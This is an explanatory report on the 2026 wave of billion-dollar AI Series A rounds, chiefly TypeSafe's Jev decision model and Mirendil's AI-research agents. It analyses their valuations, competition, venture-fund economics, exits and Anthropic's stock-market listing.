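Diogo Almeida, Sasha Sheng and Erik Gafni founded the company in 2024. Almeida had been a researcher at OpenAI, where he helped develop InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT trained with human feedback to follow instructions. Sheng had been a research engineer at Meta, and Gafni had founded a company that applied AI to DNA sequencing, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*. Also in 2024, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, chose TypeSafe and 79 other startups from more than 4,700 applicants for a programme that offered each startup up to $1 million in computing credits.

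TypeSafe raised a $40 million seed round, more than twice the median Series A in 2026. It launched Jev on 15 September. The Information's *Jev Fervor Leads to Talk of Big Valuation Boost* then reported that the company was discussing a round of $1 billion or more.

TypeSafe AI ultimately raised $870 million at a valuation of $7.5 billion. Andreessen Horowitz led the round, and its partner Martin Casado joined the board. Sequoia Capital and DCVC, an existing investor, also took part. The company gave the amount and the valuation in a footnote to a jokey blog post, *TypeSafe A raises Series AI* (2026).

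The $7.5 billion valuation in the footnote could be pre-money or post-money. If it is post-money, the investors bought 11.6% of the company. If it is pre-money, the post-money valuation is $8.37 billion and they bought 10.4%. Either way, they got about half the 21.3% that the median AI company sold in its Series A. At that median stake, $870 million would have valued TypeSafe at $4.1 billion.

The company had just over 20 employees, so it raised roughly $40 million per employee, enough to pay the existing team for about 40 years even if each person cost $1 million a year. TypeSafe plans to spend the money on hiring, wider deployment and compute, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by 潘 in *a16z领投，AI决策模型Jev爆火数周即完成8.7亿融资，估值75亿美元* for a Chinese financial news site. During the surge after the launch, TypeSafe relied on Modal Labs, a company that runs AI models for others.

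The founders' careers probably helped, especially with the seed round. But they had the same careers in August, before the launch, so their résumés don't explain why investors were discussing a billion dollars a few weeks later. Almeida's explanation is that the launch video went viral and brought in executives, developers and investors. TypeSafe's Series A therefore doesn't fit Wincek's description of founders who raise money with only a slide deck.

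### What Jev does

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop, "You charged me twice this month," and the shop's software must send the message to either the billing team or technical support. Shao (2026), in *Jev, an AI for making quick decisions, has been a viral hit*, uses a similar case to explain the model. The software sends Jev the message and the two options, and Jev returns one of them with a confidence score, such as "billing" and 97%. If the score is above a threshold the shop's developers set, perhaps 90%, the software forwards the message automatically. Otherwise, a person decides where to send it.

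Jev can also answer a yes-or-no question or score something, such as the urgency of a support ticket. It supports only those three types of request, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Jev creator TypeSafe closes $870M round at $7.5B valuation*. A general-purpose language model can do the same work, but it often replies in sentences, which the shop's software has to convert into a form it can use. Such models also need more computing power, and the cost adds up over thousands of messages a day.

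Computers have made simple decisions like this for decades, for example in spam filters. But somebody with technical knowledge usually had to build a separate classifier for each task, and these classifiers captured little of the text's meaning. With Jev, developers instead describe the task in ordinary language.

The threshold is useful only if Jev's confidence figures are calibrated, meaning that in a large group of messages given 97% confidence, about 97 in every 100 answers are correct. Suppose the shop receives 10,000 messages a day and 8,000 of them clear the threshold with an average confidence of 97%. With calibrated figures, about 240 of those would go to the wrong team. If Jev is overconfident and only 90% of those answers are right, 800 would go to the wrong team, and the shop couldn't tell from the scores.

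TypeSafe says it trained Jev specifically for calibration. Almeida argues that a model which is Einstein 95% of the time and Mr Bean the other 5% is worthless for automation. But the company had published no benchmark scores or model card (a document describing how a model works and performs) when Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026) appeared five days after the launch. This matters less than it would for a chatbot, because a customer can run Jev on a few thousand old messages and count the mistakes.

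According to TypeSafe's documentation, Jev cannot count, compare dates or do arithmetic. The shop could use Jev to tell whether a customer wants a refund, but would need ordinary code to check whether the purchase was within the last 30 days.

### How strong the evidence of demand is

The best evidence comes from Vercel, which gives developers access to many companies' models through one service. Nearly 13% of its paid teams tried Jev within a day, which Vercel said was more than twice as many teams as for any earlier model. Vercel benefits from interest in the models it offers, but it was counting its own paying customers and could compare Jev with previous launches. Botmonster Tech reported that in five days, programmers also created more than 3,000 projects exploring Jev on the code-sharing site GitHub.

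Both figures measure curiosity as well as demand. A team that sent Jev one message and never came back counts as having tried it. TypeSafe announced its round less than a month after the launch, so investors had very little data on how many customers would stay.

TypeSafe's own claims are larger and harder to check. It says that a third of the Fortune 500, or about 167 of the largest US companies, "are getting their Jev on". That could mean anything from a company-wide contract to one engineer with a work email address, though Deutscher reports it as adoption. TypeSafe declined to name the companies. 潘 reports that TypeSafe had more than a million users within days, but gives no figure for how many were paying.

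At least one named customer, the recruitment marketplace Jack & Jill, uses Jev for a specific task. It has Jev score 6,000 candidates for each open job and passes the best 2,000 to a second model for closer review. This is a real task at a useful scale, although the other 4,000 candidates are never reviewed by the second model.

### What the price implies about revenue

TypeSafe has not disclosed its revenue, but its prices and usage allow a rough estimate. In September it charged $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output, and in October it said Jev was processing trillions of tokens a day. At the list price, a trillion input tokens would bring in $42,000.

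| Tokens a day | Revenue a day | Run rate | $7.5 billion as a multiple of run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion | $84,000 | $31 million | 245 |
| 5 trillion | $210,000 | $77 million | 98 |
| 9 trillion | $378,000 | $138 million | 54 |
| 28 trillion | $1.18 million | $429 million | 17.5 |

"Trillions" most naturally means two to nine trillion, which puts the run rate between about $30 million and $140 million. Free trial credits or discounts for large customers would lower it, while fixed fees from large companies would raise it. To match the multiple of 17.5 at which investors valued Fireworks, TypeSafe would have to process three to fourteen times as many tokens without cutting its price, as the last row shows.

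That much growth is plausible for a product less than a month old. But usage in early October came right after a viral launch, when many developers were experimenting, so it could just as easily have fallen afterward.

The estimate also makes it more believable that Jev was profitable after operating costs, as Almeida said. A team of 20 might cost $10 million or $20 million a year, which even the low estimate would cover if the model was cheap enough to run. However, "operating costs" may mean only the cost of serving customers, excluding research and the training of new models, which will grow fastest now that TypeSafe has $870 million to spend.

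Jev's low price makes it easy to try, but it also means TypeSafe keeps very little of the value it creates. Suppose each of Jack & Jill's candidates takes 2,000 tokens to assess. Scoring all 6,000 with Jev uses 12 million tokens and costs 50 cents. If the second model costs 100 times as much per token, about the largest difference TypeSafe claims, using it for everyone would cost $50. Using Jev first and the second model for only 2,000 candidates costs just over $17, so TypeSafe earns 50 cents for saving Jack & Jill about $33 on each job.

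TypeSafe says it has saved customers millions of dollars. In this example, customers save about $66 for every dollar they pay, so TypeSafe could save them $3 million while earning only about $46,000. The savings give customers a good reason to stay, but they don't necessarily bring TypeSafe much revenue.

### Competition from OpenAI, Amazon and Cloudflare

OpenAI released a competing product, the Decisions API, on 6 October, three weeks after Jev's launch and three days before TypeSafe announced its round. Amazon and Cloudflare also have competing models. All three companies already sell services to many developers, who can add a decision model without signing up with a new supplier.

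OpenAI's product runs on GPT-6 Luna, a model it already had, whereas TypeSafe trained Jev for this kind of work. Shao treats OpenAI's move as perhaps the clearest sign that TypeSafe had a promising idea. The move also shows that a large lab can offer the same kind of service in weeks, though it may not match Jev's cost or accuracy. A general-purpose model may well be more expensive to run, which would give TypeSafe an advantage until a competitor trained its own specialised model, as OpenAI presumably has the resources to do.

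Customers could switch models fairly easily, and developers who chose Jev within a day of its release could leave it nearly as quickly. A program that expects "billing" or "technical support" can get those labels from any of these models, and a developer can send old messages to two of them and compare the results. The main work is resetting the confidence thresholds, because 90% from one model may not mean the same as 90% from another.

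The main risk to the valuation is therefore a fall in price. If competition forced TypeSafe to halve its price, it would need 56 trillion tokens a day, instead of 28 trillion, to reach $429 million a year. Usage would rise, since some tasks would become worth automating at the lower price, but it would have to double to keep revenue level. OpenAI and Amazon could also sell decisions at a loss for years to win customers for their other services, while TypeSafe has no other product to cover such losses.

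Casado compares TypeSafe with Cursor, an AI coding tool that Andreessen Horowitz backed early and that SpaceX bought this year for $60 billion. The comparison is a reasonable answer to the worry about competition, since Cursor became very valuable even though OpenAI and Anthropic had their own coding tools. But programmers work inside Cursor all day and get used to it, while Jev runs in the background, where the people affected by its decisions are unlikely to notice if a developer replaces it. Casado also chose his example from his own firm's successes.

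The new investors may have some protection if competition reduces the company's value. TypeSafe hasn't published the terms, but if the investors have a liquidation preference equal to their investment, they would get the full $870 million back in a $2 billion sale. Their 11.6% stake alone would be worth $232 million. That protection would make it easier for an investor to accept a high valuation based on a few weeks of usage data.

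## Mirendil: a billion dollars five months after the seed round

Mirendil, a San Francisco company building AI agents that do the work of AI researchers, announced a $1 billion Series A on 12 November 2026. It had no product on general sale at the time, and it had no product at all when it raised its $200 million seed round less than five months earlier.

### The two rounds

Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta met at Google in 2019, moved to Anthropic in late 2024 and left in December 2025, according to *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI* (Dina, 2026). In March they founded Mirendil with Shayan Salehian, an early engineer at xAI, and Tara Rezaei, a 23-year-old MIT graduate who had been a student researcher at OpenAI.

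They announced the seed round on 24 June. Andreessen Horowitz and Kleiner Perkins led it, and Nvidia invested an undisclosed amount. The Wall Street Journal put the valuation at $1 billion including the new money, according to *估值68亿！前Anthropic员工拿下融资，英伟达投了* (2026) on the Chinese technology site 智东西. At that valuation, the $200 million bought a fifth of the company.

Kleiner Perkins, which had $3.5 billion of new money to invest according to Garfinkle (2026), in *VC firms rarely reinvent themselves. Kleiner Perkins did*, then led the Series A with Clearlake Capital. Mirendil (2026) also named Google and Battery Ventures among the investors, but gave no valuation. The Wall Street Journal reported $5 billion, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026). It's unclear whether that figure includes the new billion, which makes a difference to the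 step-up:

| | If $5 billion is post-money | If $5 billion is pre-money |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-money valuation | $4 billion | $5 billion |
| Post-money valuation | $5 billion | $6 billion |
| Stake sold for $1 billion | 20% | 16.7% |
| Step-up from $1 billion | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Value of the $200 million seed stake | $800 million | $1 billion |

*Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars* (The Next Web, 2026) reports PitchBook's median step-up for 2026 as 2.2 for AI companies and 1.6 for others. Mirendil's step-up was about twice the AI median, whether its $5 billion valuation is pre-money or post-money. The headline of PYMNTS's *Anthropic Alumni Startup Sees Valuation Jump Fivefold* (2026) is right only if the valuation is pre-money. If it is post-money, a fifth of it is cash that the investors have just put in.

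Nvidia's investment, which MoveTheNeedle.news describes as coming after the seed round, could make the gain on each seed share slightly smaller than the step-up. If Nvidia paid $50 million for new shares at the seed price, for example, the $4 billion would be divided among 5% more shares, and each seed share would be worth 3.8 times its original price instead of 4 times.

Kleiner Perkins helped set the price in both rounds. As a shareholder, it probably knew more about Mirendil's progress than an outsider, which is a reason to take its price seriously. But a high price also raised the paper value of the shares it already owned. Clearlake co-led the second round, which makes the price more credible if Clearlake had no earlier stake.

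### Agents that do AI research

Improving an AI model takes a long series of experiments. To test a new mix of training data, for example, a researcher writes the code, trains a small model, finds out why the first attempt crashed, compares the result with earlier ones and decides what to try next. Mirendil wants AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, to do most of this work. Its platform, Lor, can run hundreds of agents for days at a time while a person follows their progress and stops any that go wrong.

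Mirendil hopes to sell this to people who aren't AI specialists. MoveTheNeedle.news gives the example of a robotics team that wants a model to spot machines slipping out of alignment. The team's engineers would define the warning signs and choose how to check the model, and Lor's agents would do the programming and run the experiments. River's customers, by contrast, control the training from their own programs, so Lor could take over work that River leaves to them.

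The large AI labs already have similar tools for their own staff. Bornstein and Aubakirova (2026) explain in *Investing in Mirendil* why Andreessen Horowitz thinks an independent company should sell such tools. The labs didn't design their platforms for outsiders and have little reason to equip their competitors. Anthropic even blocked advanced AI research when it released its Fable 5 model in June.

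This argument is good as long as the labs stay reluctant. OpenAI released a competitor to Jev three weeks after Jev's launch, and it could do the same here if Mirendil showed that customers would pay. Lor runs models from Anthropic and OpenAI alongside open-weight models and Mirendil's own, according to *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch* (Rojas, 2026). Mirendil therefore relies partly on suppliers that may not want their models used for this, which is a strong reason to train its own.

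### What Mirendil had shown by November

Mirendil published its first result on 21 October. One researcher, working with agents, had trained a coding model called Mirendil-Base from scratch in three and a half months, for less than $10 million in compute. The agents wrote more than 99% of the code, ran the experiments and diagnosed failures, while the researcher chose which ideas to pursue and which results to trust.

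The model has between 100 billion and 500 billion parameters. AI companies usually put dozens or hundreds of people on a model that size, according to 字母榜's *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026). Mirendil also made the project harder by ruling out existing pretraining frameworks, purchased data and copying another model's outputs.

Mirendil tested how well the model predicted code in seven collections that other people had published after its training. Scores are in bits per byte, and lower is better. A byte is usually one character of code, so Mirendil-Base's score of 0.222 means that it typically gave the correct next character a probability of about 86%. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Expand Research Roles as Mirendil Says a Researcher Directed Training* (2026) lists scores of 0.193 for Kimi K3, 0.242 for GLM-5.3, 0.243 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base and 0.247 for Nemotron-550B-Base.

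Second place among those five is impressive for one researcher, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. Mirendil-Base specialises in code, while the others are mostly general models. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 had also been through post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions but often makes it slightly worse at raw prediction. That makes Kimi K3's lead more striking and Mirendil's lead over GLM-5.3 less so. The comparison also measures how well the models predict the next character, while customers would be paying for something closer to fixing bugs.

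Mirendil was also not the first to train a strong model cheaply. In September its rival Magic reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it had matched DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base with about $0.5 million of compute and beaten every public open base model with about $4 million. Those amounts seem to cover only the training runs, whereas Mirendil's figure includes preliminary experiments, data processing and the agents' use of AI models. The more unusual part of Mirendil's result is how few people it took.

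字母榜 doubts that the project makes it much easier to train a model. A small company would still need millions of dollars and someone with the judgment to direct the agents, and Mirendil's researcher had many colleagues who had worked at the leading labs. A biologist using Lor would be a better test of what Mirendil wants to sell.

Mirendil has since trained the model further to produce Fern, which can take in up to 10 million tokens at once, enough for several days of an agent's work. A researcher could give it the complete logs of a failed training run along with the code, though being able to take in that much text doesn't guarantee that Fern will reliably find the line that explains the failure. When Mirendil announced the Series A, customers could not yet use Fern and could use Lor only by invitation. Lor was free during the trial, according to EconoTimes' *Mirendil Raises $1 Billion to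 Broaden Access to AI Research Tools* (2026).

### Why a company with cheap models needs a billion dollars

Mirendil-Base cost at most 5% of the seed round. At $10 million each, $1 billion would pay for another hundred models like it.

Mirendil has published no detailed spending plan, saying only that the money will help individuals do work that once required a whole team. Its other announcements give a better idea of how it will spend the money. In October it was already training two larger models, Mirendil-Base-Large and Mirendil-Base-XL, and had completed about 80% and 19% of the training, respectively. It also has a multi-year agreement to use Google Cloud's AI chips and Nvidia's hardware. Some of the $1 billion will therefore probably go back to Google, which invested in the round, much as some of River's money may go back to River's investors.

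In *Mirendil* (Hamid, 2026), Kleiner Perkins describes the models as a means to an end and argues that better models do better research, which produces better models. If so, Mirendil should spend as much as it can on each cycle, because every improvement makes the next one easier. But the company says it has not reached fully autonomous self-improvement, and one good model doesn't show how much faster the next will come.

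Another, simpler explanation is that agents replace researchers' labour but every experiment still needs chips, and a researcher with hundreds of agents can run far more experiments. If each of Mirendil's 20 or so technical staff directed one project the size of Mirendil-Base after another, they would complete almost 70 a year. At $10 million each, that would cost nearly $700 million, and the $1 billion would last about a year and a half. The company is unlikely to work exactly this way, but the estimate shows how a lab can train cheap models and still have a very large compute bill.

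The low cost could also help Mirendil's competitors. If one person with agents can build a competitive model in a few months, so can one person at another company, especially if it has access to the same Anthropic and OpenAI models. Mirendil's advantage would have to come from Lor, from its larger models or from knowing which experiments are worth running. Investors who back the founders' experience are betting mostly on that knowledge.

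### Did the founders raise the money on a presentation alone?

The seed round fits Wincek's account of well-known founders raising money with only a slide deck. The Mirendil-Base project would have started in early July, three and a half months before 21 October. The seed investors had already committed their $200 million by then, so they were investing in a plan and four people.

That is normal for a seed round, apart from the amount. Andreessen Horowitz once described seed investing as a bet on "a team, an idea, and little else", according to Blockworks' *a16z Launches $400M Seed Fund To Expand Into New Technology*. Mirendil's seed round was half the size of the $400M fund the firm was then launching.

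The Series A is less clear. On 22 September, a month before Mirendil published anything about its model, Bloomberg reported talks at a $5 billion valuation. But the project was already more than two months old, and Kleiner Perkins, as an existing investor, could have seen early results. As at TypeSafe, the founders' careers alone can't explain the rise in price. Promising private results could explain it, and so could competition among investors for a well-known team.

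When Mirendil announced its $1 billion round, it had a real technical result but had disclosed no revenue. Rojas notes that much of the company's public case rests on that one result. Mirendil had much less evidence of demand than TypeSafe, which had thousands of developers trying its product.

### Past employers as a reason to invest

The investors cite specific work by the founders. Mehta built the first version of Anthropic's automated research platform, initially alone, and Bornstein and Aubakirova say he saw what it took to extend it across the company. Neyshabur co-led the Google team behind Minerva, an early model for solving mathematics problems, and later a group at Anthropic that aimed to build an AI scientist. Labs publish little about tools like these, so hiring or backing the people who built them may be the only way to get that knowledge. Founders from the labs can also recruit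 former colleagues, and Mirendil's first 20 researchers and engineers came from Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

However, it is hard to credit a lab's successes to any one employee. Neyshabur and Mehta had a lot of compute and many capable colleagues at Google and Anthropic, and they spent only about a year at Anthropic. Neither investor's account mentions any of the four founders having run a company or sold a product to businesses. The credential is also becoming less rare. Rojas lists Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Recursive Superintelligence as other well-funded new labs.

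Research gives some support to investing in people. Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws (2017), in *Attracting Early-Stage Investors*, ran an experiment on AngelList, a site that connects startups with investors. They randomly varied what investors saw about each startup. Information about the founding team, such as where its members had studied or worked, made investors noticeably more interested, while information about the startup's progress had little effect on the average investor. The experiment measured interest rather than returns, although the researchers argue that choosing startups this way is rational.

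*Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (Azoulay, Jones, Kim and colleagues, 2020) found that US founders who had worked in the same industry as their startup were substantially more likely to build a very successful company. Such experience is closer to Mehta's case than simply having worked for a famous employer. *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship* (Gompers, Kovner, Lerner and colleagues, 2010) found that venture-backed founders who had already taken a company public had about a 30% chance of succeeding again, compared with roughly 20% for first-time founders. Part of these differences may arise because investors give such founders more money and better introductions, which would help almost anyone.

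Even if a strong background raises the odds of success, it doesn't justify any price. Suppose Mirendil is worth $5 billion post-money and will either succeed or become worthless. Ignoring later dilution, investors with a 20% chance of success need it to reach $25 billion to break even on average. A 30% chance lowers that to about $17 billion. The median AI company at Series A, worth about $100 million after its round, would need to reach only $500 million at 20% odds. Most of Mirendil's price therefore depends on how big investors think the company could become, and the founders' careers are much weaker evidence of that than of its odds of success.

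## The venture funds that pay for billion-dollar rounds

A few very large venture firms led the biggest Series A rounds of 2026. Andreessen Horowitz led TypeSafe AI's, General Catalyst co-led River AI's, and Kleiner Perkins co-led Mirendil's. At the prices they paid, these firms need some of the startups to become worth tens of billions of dollars. That is more plausible than it was a few years ago, because SpaceX and Anthropic both listed in 2026 at more than a trillion dollars. The largest firms also had far more money to invest than their rivals, which probably pushed prices up.

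### Why one company can decide a fund's result

Suppose a $1 billion fund charges its limited partners 2% a year for ten years and keeps 20% of the profits. The fees come to $200 million, which leaves $800 million to invest in startups. For the limited partners to double their money, those investments must return $2.25 billion, about 2.8 times what they cost. The first $1 billion repays the limited partners, who then get 80% of the other $1.25 billion, which is another $1 billion.

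Most startups return much less than that. If the fund put $40 million into each of 20 companies, the results might look like this:

| Result | Companies | Cost | Proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 12 | $480 million | $0 |
| Twice the cost | 6 | $240 million | $480 million |
| Ten times the cost | 1 | $40 million | $400 million |
| 34 times the cost | 1 | $40 million | $1,370 million |
| Total | 20 | $800 million | $2,250 million |

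The best company provides 61% of the proceeds. Without it, the fund would bring in $880 million and the limited partners would lose money. If the managers had been more careful and recovered their investment in half of the failures, the fund would have gained only $240 million. Missing the best company is therefore a much worse mistake than backing several bad ones, and a manager who believes a startup could be that company has a reason to pay almost any price for it.

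Doubling the money isn't even a very good result. The ten-year US government bond yielded 5.02% on 4 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). At that rate, $1 billion would grow to about $1.63 billion in ten years with very little risk. (The comparison is slightly unfair to venture funds, which collect the money from their limited partners gradually.)

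Very few startups become large enough to make up for a fund's other losses. PitchBook's *Q4 2025 Emerging Tech Indicator* estimates that roughly 0.5% of startups with early funding reach a $1 billion valuation, or about 4% of those backed by the investors it ranks highest. The top investors may choose better companies or help them more, but they also set many of the valuations themselves. Mirendil reached a $1 billion valuation in its seed round because Andreessen Horowitz and Kleiner Perkins agreed to invest at that price, and nobody has made any cash from it yet.

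### Who raised the money

Funds of more than $1 billion raised almost 72% of US venture fund capital in 2026 up to June, according to PitchBook figures in Garfinkle (2026), *As mega-funds grab 72% of all capital raised*. First-time managers raised less than 10%. The 72% figure covers only about half a year, so a few big closings could have changed it a lot. The largest was Andreessen Horowitz's $15 billion, raised across several funds, according to Dakota's *Q1 2026 Venture Capital Activity Report*.

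Limited partners were already favouring established firms in January, Garfinkle (2026) reported in *2025 U.S. VC deal value soared to $339.4 billion, says PitchBook*. A pension fund with $500 million to invest can give it to a few large firms much more easily than it can vet 50 small ones. New managers also have no track record, and building one takes years because funds are slow to pay out.

Kyle Stanford, who directs PitchBook's research on US venture capital, told Garfinkle that the largest firms win deals "by pricing out the rest of the market". Suppose a $100 million fund offers a startup $10 million for a 20% stake, and a large firm offers $25 million for the same stake. Most founders would take the larger offer. To match it, the small fund would have to put a quarter of its money into one startup.

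Small funds can respond by investing earlier, when startups need less money, or by accepting a smaller stake alongside a large firm. But large firms sometimes invest early too, as Mirendil's seed round shows.

Stanford expects the imbalance to last or get worse. Josh Wolfe of Lux Capital, an investor in Flapping Airplanes, thinks 90% of the more than 3,000 US venture firms won't survive the decade. That seems too high, if only because a firm that raised a ten-year fund in 2022 will still be managing it in 2031. Many more firms could stay open but fail to raise another fund, and they would then stop competing for new deals.

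### What a $50 million cheque means to Andreessen Horowitz

Wincek told Chittum that multistage firms barely notice the difference between a $10 million cheque and a $50 million one. Andreessen Horowitz is a good test of that claim. Of the $15 billion it announced in January, the firm assigned $6.75 billion to growth investments in more mature companies, $1.7 billion to a fund for infrastructure startups, and the rest to other funds.

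| Source of the money | $10 million as a share | $50 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All $15 billion | 0.07% | 0.33% |
| Growth fund, $6.75 billion | 0.15% | 0.74% |
| Infrastructure fund, $1.7 billion | 0.6% | 2.9% |
| A small firm's $200 million fund | 5% | 25% |

Wincek is right about the firm as a whole, where even a $50 million cheque is a third of one percent of the total. She is less right about the infrastructure fund, which could write about 136 cheques of $10 million after fees of 20%, but only 27 of $50 million.

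The higher price also changes which companies make money for the fund. Suppose the firm could have bought 20% of a startup for $10 million but has to pay $50 million because others are bidding. If the startup later sells for $5 billion, the stake is worth $1 billion, ignoring dilution, and the profit is $950 million instead of $990 million. If the startup sells for $250 million, the stake is worth $50 million, and the firm makes nothing instead of $40 million. Because moderate successes no longer make a profit, the fund depends even more on finding a huge one.

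Andreessen Horowitz hasn't said how much of TypeSafe's $870 million Series A it provided, but half would be $435 million. That is 26% of the infrastructure fund and 6.4% of the growth fund. Much of the firm's money therefore probably came from the growth fund or from several funds together. If so, TypeSafe raised its Series A partly from a fund meant for later rounds, which would help explain why the round was so large.

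A firm with $15 billion also needs much larger winners than a small one. On the terms in the earlier example, its companies would have to return almost $34 billion for its limited partners to double their money. If the firm owned 10% of each company at the end, the companies would have to be worth nearly $340 billion in total. For a $200 million fund with the same 10% stakes, the total would be only $4.5 billion. One company that sold for $10 billion would more than meet the small fund's target, but would provide only 3% of what the large firm needs.

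Fund managers earn large fees even if their investments do poorly. A 2% fee on $15 billion is $300 million a year. This rewards a firm for raising as much as it can and then finding startups that can absorb the money. Poor returns would eventually make it harder to raise later funds, but a firm usually raises its next fund years before the results of the last one are clear.

### What a tenfold gain on TypeSafe would take

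Suppose an investor buys shares in TypeSafe at a post-money valuation of $7.5 billion and wants ten times the money back. If TypeSafe never issues another share, the company needs to be worth $75 billion. If it sells 10% of itself in each of three later rounds, the investor keeps 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, of the original percentage. The company would then have to be worth $75 billion divided by 0.729, or about $103 billion.

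| Post-money valuation at purchase | Exit value for a tenfold gain, no dilution | After three rounds of 10% | After three rounds of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million (the median AI company) | $1 billion | $1.4 billion | $2 billion |
| $5 billion (Mirendil, as reported) | $50 billion | $69 billion | $98 billion |
| $7.5 billion (TypeSafe) | $75 billion | $103 billion | $146 billion |

If the $7.5 billion was TypeSafe's pre-money valuation, the three-round figure in the middle column rises from $103 billion to $115 billion. Issuing new shares to employees would raise all these figures further.

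If TypeSafe sold for the $60 billion that SpaceX paid for Cursor, its Series A investors would make eight times their money before dilution, or 5.8 times after three later rounds that each diluted them by 10%. That would be an excellent return, but well short of the return on the best company in the example fund, and few startups ever approach Cursor's price. With the same sale price and dilution, an investor in the median AI company's Series A would make more than 400 times their money.

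Annual returns also depend on how long a gain takes. A tenfold gain is a return of 58% a year over five years, but 17% a year over fifteen. SpaceX listed 24 years after it was founded in 2002, whereas Anthropic took about five years.

### The exits of 2026

US venture-backed companies produced $2.2 trillion of exit value in the first half of 2026, according to *In 2026 so far, U.S. VCs have deployed a record-shattering $412.7 billion* (Garfinkle, 2026). An exit is a sale or stock-market listing that lets investors turn their shares into cash. Stanford said SpaceX accounted for almost all of the total. Its listing in June contributed $1.7 trillion, and its purchase of xAI in February contributed $250 billion. Cursor's $60 billion exit was due to appear in the next quarter's figures.

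The total probably counts xAI twice. SpaceX already owned xAI when it listed, so the $1.7 trillion should include the value investors placed on xAI. Only about $250 billion is left for all other companies, give or take about $100 billion because of rounding. US venture investors put $412.7 billion into startups in the same six months.

Exit value also includes shares that investors have not yet sold. SpaceX sold about $75 billion of shares when it listed, or 4% of its value. Earlier investors typically have to wait some months before they can sell, and what they get depends on the price by then. SpaceX was worth $2.1 trillion at the end of its first day and about $1.95 trillion in November, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The result for Cursor's investors depends partly on how SpaceX paid. If they received SpaceX shares, the value of their holding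 is still uncertain, but the shares are much easier to sell than their stakes in Cursor were.

Companies worth a few billion dollars have found it harder to go public. Stanford told Garfinkle that they have to compete for the investment banks' second-best teams because the best are working on SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI. This gives funds another reason to prefer a small chance of backing an enormous company to a better chance of backing a moderately large one.

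Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November, the day Chittum published the Series A figures and wrote that the listing would test private investors' enthusiasm. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 and raised $81.3 billion, more than SpaceX or any other company has raised in a listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

The first two weeks of trading gave no clear result. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17. Faridi (2026) reported in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* that they fell as low as $75.61 on 24 November before closing at $81.91. Reuters' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* (2026) called the drop "a striking unwind". The shares then rose for six trading days in a row and closed at $121.04 on 3 December, 46% above the offer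 price.

News reports give different valuations for Anthropic because they use different share counts. ABC News put it at $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading, which implies about 18 billion shares. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) used a smaller count for the same day and price. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) gave $1.58 trillion for 3 December, which implies about 13 billion shares. The higher count probably includes shares that Anthropic has promised to employees or hasn't yet issued. The table applies both counts to each price.

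| Time | Share price | Value with 18 billion shares | Value with 13 billion shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer, 18 November | $83.00 | $1.49 trillion | $1.08 trillion |
| Open, 19 November | $111.50 | $2.01 trillion | $1.46 trillion |
| Close, 19 November | $97.17 | $1.75 trillion | $1.27 trillion |
| Close, 24 November | $81.91 | $1.47 trillion | $1.07 trillion |
| Close, 3 December | $121.04 | $2.18 trillion | $1.58 trillion |

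Anthropic's shares rose by a quarter over those two weeks, although a reader comparing the $1.75 trillion with the $1.58 trillion would think the company had lost value.

Between 24 November and 3 December, Anthropic's value rose by at least $500 billion, more than US venture funds had invested in all startups in the first half of the year. Its business is unlikely to have changed that much in six trading days. The swings may be partly due to how few shares investors could trade, since Anthropic had sold only between 5% and 8% of them. Some investors may also have bought early because funds that track the Nasdaq-100 have to buy Anthropic when it joins the index on 21 December. Nasdaq announced the addition only after the close on 3 December, but its rule admitting large new companies after 15 trading days was already public.

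Early investors have still made large gains on paper. Sound Ventures turned $435 million into an Anthropic stake worth $7 billion, according to a Fortune headline linked from Garfinkle's *87.5% of venture dollars went to AI. The rest fought over scraps* (2026). The stake is worth about 16 times the original investment, which was similar in size to the cheques that the largest Series A rounds now require.

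### Are the prices a bubble?

In a bubble, buyers pay more than a company's likely profits could justify, usually because they expect somebody else to pay even more later. The best argument that 2026 isn't a bubble is that the most successful startups are now worth much more. Facebook was worth about $104 billion when it listed in 2012, an extraordinary amount at the time. At its offer price, Anthropic was worth 10 to 14 times as much. If the best outcome is ten times larger and equally likely, a fund can pay ten times as much for the same chance and be no worse off.

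The very large rounds look reasonable on this argument. If River is worth $5 billion, as its reported target suggests, then River, Mirendil, TypeSafe and Flapping Airplanes have a combined valuation of $23.5 billion. For investors to make 2.8 times their money across all four after three later rounds that each dilute them by 10%, the companies would need a combined value of about $91 billion. That is about one and a half times Cursor's value, and the group could reach it even if some of the companies failed completely.

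The prices of the whole year's Series A rounds are harder to justify. If investors received 20% of the companies for their $42 billion, they would need to get back $118 billion to make 2.8 times their money. If three later rounds each sold 10% of the companies, the investors' 20% would shrink to 14.6%, and the companies would have to be worth about $810 billion in total. If the later rounds each sold 20%, as ordinary startups' rounds often do, the total would have to be $1.15 trillion.

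One company the size of Anthropic would cover that, as would 14 to 19 companies the size of Cursor. But companies as large as Anthropic are rare. SpaceX and Anthropic were founded 19 years apart, and although OpenAI may well be a third, that is still far fewer than one for each year's new startups. Prices in 2026 therefore make sense for venture investors as a group only if AI produces trillion-dollar companies much more often than venture capital has so far. That could happen, but it is a lot to assume, and prices were probably too high on average, though a fund that happens to own the next Anthropic would still do very well.

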